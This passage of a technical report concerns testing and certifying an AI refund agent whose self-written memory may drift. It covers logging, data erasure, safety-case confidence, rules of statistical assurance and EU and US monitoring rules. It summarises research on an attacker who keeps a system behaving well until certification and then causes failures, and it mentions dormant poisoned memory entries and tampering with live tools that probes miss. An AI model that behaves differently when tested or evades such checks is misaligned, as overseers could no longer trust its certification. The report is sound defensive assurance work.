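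Relying parties also need to know whether the probes were good tests. The verifier can publish a hash of the probe set at the start, computed with a secret random string so that nobody can confirm guesses about the contents. When it retires the set, it publishes the probes and the string. Anyone can then confirm that these were the probes it used and judge how hard they were. Until then, relying parties have to trust the verifier or send an expert to inspect the set in confidence. The probes are also not fully secret if the model runs on a provider's servers, because the provider receives every probe.

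### What full logging allowed in Springdrift

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that keeps an agent running for weeks and records nearly everything it does. The software adds new records without overwriting old ones, and works out the current memory by replaying the records. Over 23 days, on 19 of which the agent was in use, it made 24,035 log entries and 3,797 tool calls. The stored records took up 41 megabytes. At that rate, a year of records would take up less than a gigabyte.

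Brady uses the logs to reconstruct one 56-second piece of work, including its six model calls, five tool calls and safety checks. An investigator looking into a forbidden refund would want the same detail. The agent also found a serious fault in its own software, which passed questions from its helper agents to the main agent as if the operator had typed them. Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool responsible.

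Brady acknowledges that one agent with one operator is little evidence that such logging works elsewhere. The paper's five episodes are illustrations chosen from 98 log entries about problems, and nobody systematically checked the agent's diagnoses. The reported success rate of 77.5% comes from summaries that a language model in the system writes after each task, so it is partly self-reported. The operator used seven models and adjusted the safety limits during the period, so the logs are unsuitable as a baseline for measuring drift. The paper also dates the reconstructed episode to 15 March in one place and 28 March in another.

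Springdrift saves its logs in git, a version-control system that links saved versions by hash, but sending a copy elsewhere is optional. Without an outside copy, the operator could rewrite the history.

### Deleting personal data

The refund agent's notes contain customers' names, orders and complaints, so never deleting anything is a poor rule for it. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but other rules require companies to keep logs. Birkholz and colleagues list minimum periods of six months for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act and 12 months under the payment card industry's standard, and recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months.

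The conflict is smaller if the permanent log contains only hashes, as Reilly requires. The shop can then erase a note's text without breaking the chain. But someone could guess the text of a short note, such as a customer's name and the sum refunded, and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the harness can add a random string to each note before hashing it, then erase the string along with the text. A lawyer would need to assess whether the remaining hash counts as personal data. The format for agent conversations may get a similar option, since slides from the July IETF meeting describe removing a single entry with personal data while keeping the rest of the record.

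Deleting notes makes attestation harder. If the agent drifts because of a note the shop has since erased, nobody can read the note or test its effect. Erasing a note also changes the memory, so the live agent no longer matches the hash in its latest attestation record. The shop should log each deletion and count it towards the limit of 200 changes.

The shop also has to erase the note from every memory copy it kept for investigating alarms. It can reduce this work by deleting those copies once the attestation record expires and any investigation ends, while keeping the hashes and test results longer. The original baseline can stay in use for years because its memory states came from simulated customers.

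## How a missing programme limits assurance confidence

Suppose the refund shop never sets up an attestation programme. In December, an assessor working for the payment company asks for evidence that the agent meets its 5% claim, and the shop sends its approval test report from August. The report is genuine and the results were good, but it is weaker evidence than the payment company needs.

### From the approved agent to the running one

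The gap appears when the assessor writes out the reasoning in steps:

1. The approval tests give evidence about the agent with its staging memory, S₀.
2. The payment company relies on a claim about the agent as it runs now, with memory Sₜ.
3. The evidence about S₀ supports the claim about Sₜ only if nothing the agent has written since then has changed how it decides refunds.
4. Nothing supports that condition unless someone has tested the agent again or can show in some other way that it holds.

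The confidence that this reasoning supports is a product. Let A mean that the approval tests reached the right answer, and N that the agent's notes have not broken the claim since:

confidence now = P(A) × P(N given A)

This leaves out the small chance that the shop approved a bad agent that has since improved. A product of two probabilities can't exceed either one, so doubt about N caps the assessor's confidence, however good the approval tests were.

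Doubt about N is not evidence against the agent. Its notes may have left it as careful as it was in August, or made it more careful. But the assessor doesn't know whether they did, and can't assume so, because memory made agents less safe in most of the experiments that tested its effect.

A shop that tested its agent with simulated memories in staging has only weak support for N. Suppose it simulated 20 different histories and the agent stayed within its claim after each one. The chance that a new history breaks the claim could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 good results in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Real customers may also teach the agent things that simulated ones didn't.

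### How a safety case treats the missing step

Safety engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. In the refund agent's safety case, the top claim is that the agent meets its 5% limit now, which depends on both A and N. The staging results support A, but the shop has no evidence for N.

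In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) warned that a change after release might invalidate a safety case's evidence or argument. They proposed a way to highlight the affected parts, but someone first has to know that the system has changed. In conventional engineering people usually do, and Lee and colleagues write that the justification stays largely stable until the next design change or certification. They point out that AI weakens the assumption of stability, because an outside supplier can update a model without notice. Writable memory weakens it further. The refund agent changes its own memory about 55 times a day, and none of those changes prompts a review. Mirto and colleagues describe the same mismatch with classical testing, which treats correctness as something testers establish before deployment.

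*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which has strict rules for handling doubts about a claim. If investigators refute a doubt, the claim stands. If they confirm a doubt that directly contradicts the claim, the claim is false. If nobody has resolved the doubt, the claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it. The refund agent's untested memory is an unresolved doubt, so the claim about the running agent is unsupported, not false. It would be false if the running agent had just been tested on 400 cases and had paid 29 or more forbidden refunds.

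Other measures can hide the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts how many of the listed doubts have been resolved. If the assessor lists ten doubts and the shop resolves nine, the score is 9|10. That looks nearly complete, but the whole claim may depend on resolving the tenth. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) instead relates confidence to both the number and severity of the doubts.

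A dynamic safety case goes on collecting evidence during live use. In the method of Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, each claim has three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r good results and s bad ones, and the usual settings, they are

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

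u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A batch of new results with no violations raises confidence, and violations cut it immediately, a deliberate departure from standard Bayesian updating. For measures that are updated less often, Herd and Heinemann suggest giving old results less weight so that they don't dominate.

The refund agent's staging test with its starting memory had 397 good results and three bad ones. That gives a belief of 0.988 that the agent will handle a hard case within policy, with disbelief of 0.007 and uncertainty of 0.005. If the assessor counts each run as a hundredth of a run, belief falls to 0.66, disbelief stays at about 0.005 and uncertainty rises to 0.33. The lost belief becomes uncertainty, which is the right way to treat missing evidence. But the factor of a hundred is arbitrary, and an assessor can't use the method to work out how fast evidence about an agent's memory goes stale.

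Herd and Heinemann demonstrated their method only in simulated driving, on a traffic-cone detector that doesn't rewrite itself as it works. The method also assumes that batches are independent, but consecutive tests of the refund agent share nearly all of its notes.

### Twenty-six weeks with and without tests

An invented example shows how quickly the cap can tighten. The assessor is 95% confident at approval, and each week there is a 2% chance that the agent's notes break the claim. Without tests, a broken claim stays broken. After 26 weeks, the assessor's confidence is

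0.95 × 0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.56

Now suppose the shop tests the agent every week. Each test has an even chance of catching a broken claim, there are no false alarms, and the shop repairs any fault at once. Let x be the chance that an unnoticed fault remains just after a test. Once it settles,

x = ½ [x + 0.02(1 − x)]

which gives x ≈ 2%. By the end of the following week the chance has risen to about 4%. Confidence therefore moves between 93% just after a test and 91% just before the next, however long the agent runs.

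This calculation assumes that the probes catch half of the drift in each test, and that a fault one test misses may turn up in the next. Suppose instead that drift is split evenly between clothes and garden furniture, and the probes catch all drift about clothes but none about furniture. The furniture faults then accumulate, and confidence falls to about 73% after 26 weeks. Repeating the same probes won't catch these faults, so the shop has to write new probes.

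Nobody at the shop without a programme knows whether the 2% is right, which is a more basic problem. The table shows the assessor's confidence after 26 weeks for different rates.

| Weekly chance of claim-breaking drift | No tests | Weekly tests that catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 95% |
| 2% | 56% | 91% |
| 5% | 25% | 86% |
| 10% | 6% | 78% |

An assessor who doesn't know which row applies can't defend any figure in the "no tests" column, so reporting "unsupported" is more honest than reporting "56%". Published experiments can't show which row applies, because they measured other agents. Experts would also be guessing about the effect of notes that nobody has tested. The same limit applies to the panel of language models that Barrett and colleagues used in place of experts to estimate such probabilities, although they consider its results reproducible.

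With weekly tests, the result depends much less on the row, mainly because the shop keeps finding and repairing drift. The tests measure the drift rate itself poorly. Half a year without an alarm on one agent is consistent with a weekly drift rate of up to 11%, even if the tests miss nothing. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 weeks without an alarm, or fewer if the operator can pool results from several similar agents.

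The starting 95% is also hard to achieve. Barrett and colleagues examined a small piece of a cyber misuse safety case, which had seven parts that all had to hold. For 95% confidence overall, each part needed about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Every extra claim lowers the total, even if it makes the argument more careful. Percentages like these are more useful for comparing two programmes than for deciding whether an agent is safe enough.

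### When an operator can do without repeated tests

The argument depends on step 4, and some operators have another way to support the condition. Others can avoid relying on it.

An operator can make sure that N holds by freezing the agent's memory or restoring the starting copy before every session. The assessor then needs only a hash of the memory and a check of the manifest. This works if the agent has nowhere else to leave notes for itself, such as customer records or a shared folder. Less frequent resets also help. With a 2% weekly chance of drift, a weekly reset keeps confidence at or above 93% (0.95 × 0.98), slightly better than the weekly tests in the example. But resets suit only agents that don't need to build up experience.

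Tight permissions can make the behavioural claim unnecessary. The shop could replace its 5% claim with a promise that the agent pays out at most £2,000 a day, and only to the accounts that paid for the orders. The payment tool enforces both limits whatever the notes contain. This is enough if the payment company cares only about the size of its losses. Barrett and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which a developer may have more confidence in a weaker claim. But permissions don't help with judgement, so the agent could still refuse valid refunds or favour customers who complain loudly.

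Incident reports are enough when people notice nearly every failure quickly and can undo it. An agent that books meeting rooms may qualify, because two groups will arrive at a double-booked room. The refund agent's customers would complain about wrong refusals, but few would report a refund they shouldn't have received. If the agent pays ten forbidden refunds a month and each has a 5% chance of being reported, there is a 60% chance that a month passes without a report. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes similar weaknesses in public incident data. A workshop participant complained that the data depend heavily on news coverage, and each database has its own criteria.

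Low stakes can justify going without a programme, but they don't raise anyone's confidence. *Assurance 2.0* accepts that not every system needs the highest level of assurance, and several safety standards have graded levels for this reason. The paper still requires someone to assess the remaining risk and accept it openly. For an agent that suggests titles for internal newsletters, one sentence may be enough. The probes alone cost too little to be a good reason for skipping a programme. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay experiments cost about three cents a run, so 60 probes a day at that price would cost about $650 a year. Staff time to write probes and investigate alarms probably costs far more, and for a minor agent that cost may exceed any harm the agent could do.

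### Why a full programme also has a ceiling

Even a perfect test result leaves room for rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure.

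Writable memory makes this harder, because the runs have to test a memory state that still resembles the live one. The shop can keep each test short by running many copies of the agent at once, and at three cents a run, 30,000 runs cost about $900. But the refund agent's attestation expires after 200 memory changes, so the shop would have to repeat the test about 100 times a year, for about $90,000. It would also have to find enough fresh cases each time. This is another reason to guard against rare, serious failures with limits in software outside the model.

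More runs don't help against an attacker who waits until the tests are over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper from October, proved how much damage such an attacker can do. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Before certification, the attacker can leave the system behaving exactly like one that nobody has attacked.
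- The attacker learns when the evaluator issues the certificate, and still has access afterwards.
- The evaluator can't withdraw the certificate and doesn't inspect later work.

The attacker can then cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

H (v − p)(1 − γ)

Here H is the number of tasks the certificate allows without inspection, v is the failure rate during an attack, p is the rate without one, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an unattacked system gets its certificate. If an attacker could make the refund agent wrong in half of its cases, and 95% of sound agents pass, a certificate that covers 200 cases allows about 95 wrong refunds, and one that covers 5,000 allows about 2,375. Covering fewer cases per certificate lowers these numbers, but a stricter test doesn't if sound agents still pass it as often.

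In the refund shop, an attacker who alters the replies of live tools wouldn't even have to wait. The probes run on a copy with stand-in tools, so they would miss the attack, and only checks on the agent's real work could catch it.

Ordinary drift doesn't fit Singh's assumptions, because the agent's notes take effect whether or not a certificate has been issued. A planted memory entry that stays inactive until a certain topic comes up comes closer to fitting. But Singh's more exact result about the attacker's best strategy also assumes that an intervention has no lasting effect on later tasks, so anyone applying it to poisoned memory first has to show that its assumptions hold.

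Singh tested the idea on simulated banking tasks with gpt-4.1-mini, an older model. After 48 successful certifications, the agent committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack on and in none of 191 with it off. Singh then continued monitoring after certification and permanently stopped the agent at the first alarm. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and current score. Much of the gain came from stopping early, since the agent completed only about half of its planned tasks. The violation rate per completed task fell from 50% to about 31%. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 series of tasks without an attack.

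### What EU and US rules ask for after deployment

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and check that it still complies. Providers must have a written monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

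The amendment also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 formally applies to Article 72, because the article is outside the postponed chapter. But the postponed chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so Article 72's monitoring duty probably has no practical effect until the dates in the right-hand column.

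Systems already in use get a further exemption. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date has no additional obligations while its design stays materially unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is a poor fit for agents with writable memory, because an agent's design can stay the same for years while its notes change its behaviour, and it is unclear whether the notes would ever count as a design change.

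In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for monitoring after deployment, with plans for handling incidents and taking systems out of service. Rao and colleagues go further and consider repeated testing after deployment necessary, partly because tests before release can't reproduce real conditions. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found that the field lacks trusted standards for monitoring methods. They also list how often to monitor as an open question.

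Neither Article 72 nor NIST's guidance prescribes behavioural probes or a test interval. An operator could follow either and still have no recent test of its agent's current memory, so an assessor has to ask for one specifically.

### Wording an assessor's finding

A useful finding names the memory state behind each piece of evidence. The examples below are illustrations for the refund agent, not standard forms.

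If the shop has no programme, the assessor could write:

In August 2026, tests using the agent's staging memory supported the claim that it pays forbidden refunds in at most 5% of hard cases. The agent has since changed its memory 5,040 times, and nobody has tested it with the current contents. The claim is therefore unsupported for the agent as it runs now, although we found no evidence that the agent exceeds the 5% limit. Until someone tests it with its current memory, the payment company should rely only on limits that software outside the agent enforces.

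Many operators may have part of a programme. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of responsible-AI controls for machine-learning systems in production. The controls often covered isolated parts of the work, and rarely connected live measurements with the system's history, the people responsible and the evidence of compliance. The review covers published designs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in companies. For a shop that runs its own tests from time to time, the finding could be:

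> On 10 November 2026, the shop's staff ran 400 hard cases on a copy of the agent's memory after change 3,900 and counted 7 forbidden refunds. This supports the 5% claim for that memory if the staff copied the right memory and scored the runs correctly. We could not check either. The agent has changed its memory 1,140 times since then. Our confidence in the claim about the running agent is limited, and an independent test of its current memory would raise it most.

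With a full programme, the assessor can support a claim about the present, for a limited time:

> On 1 December 2026, an independent verifier tested the agent, using its memory as of change 5,040, on 400 newly drawn hard cases and counted 7 forbidden refunds (95% interval 0.7% to 3.6%). The memory matched the log, and the other components matched the manifest. These results support the 5% claim until change 5,240 or 8 December, whichever comes first. They do not cover requests unlike the test cases, failures too rare to appear in 400 runs, or attacks that affect only the live system.
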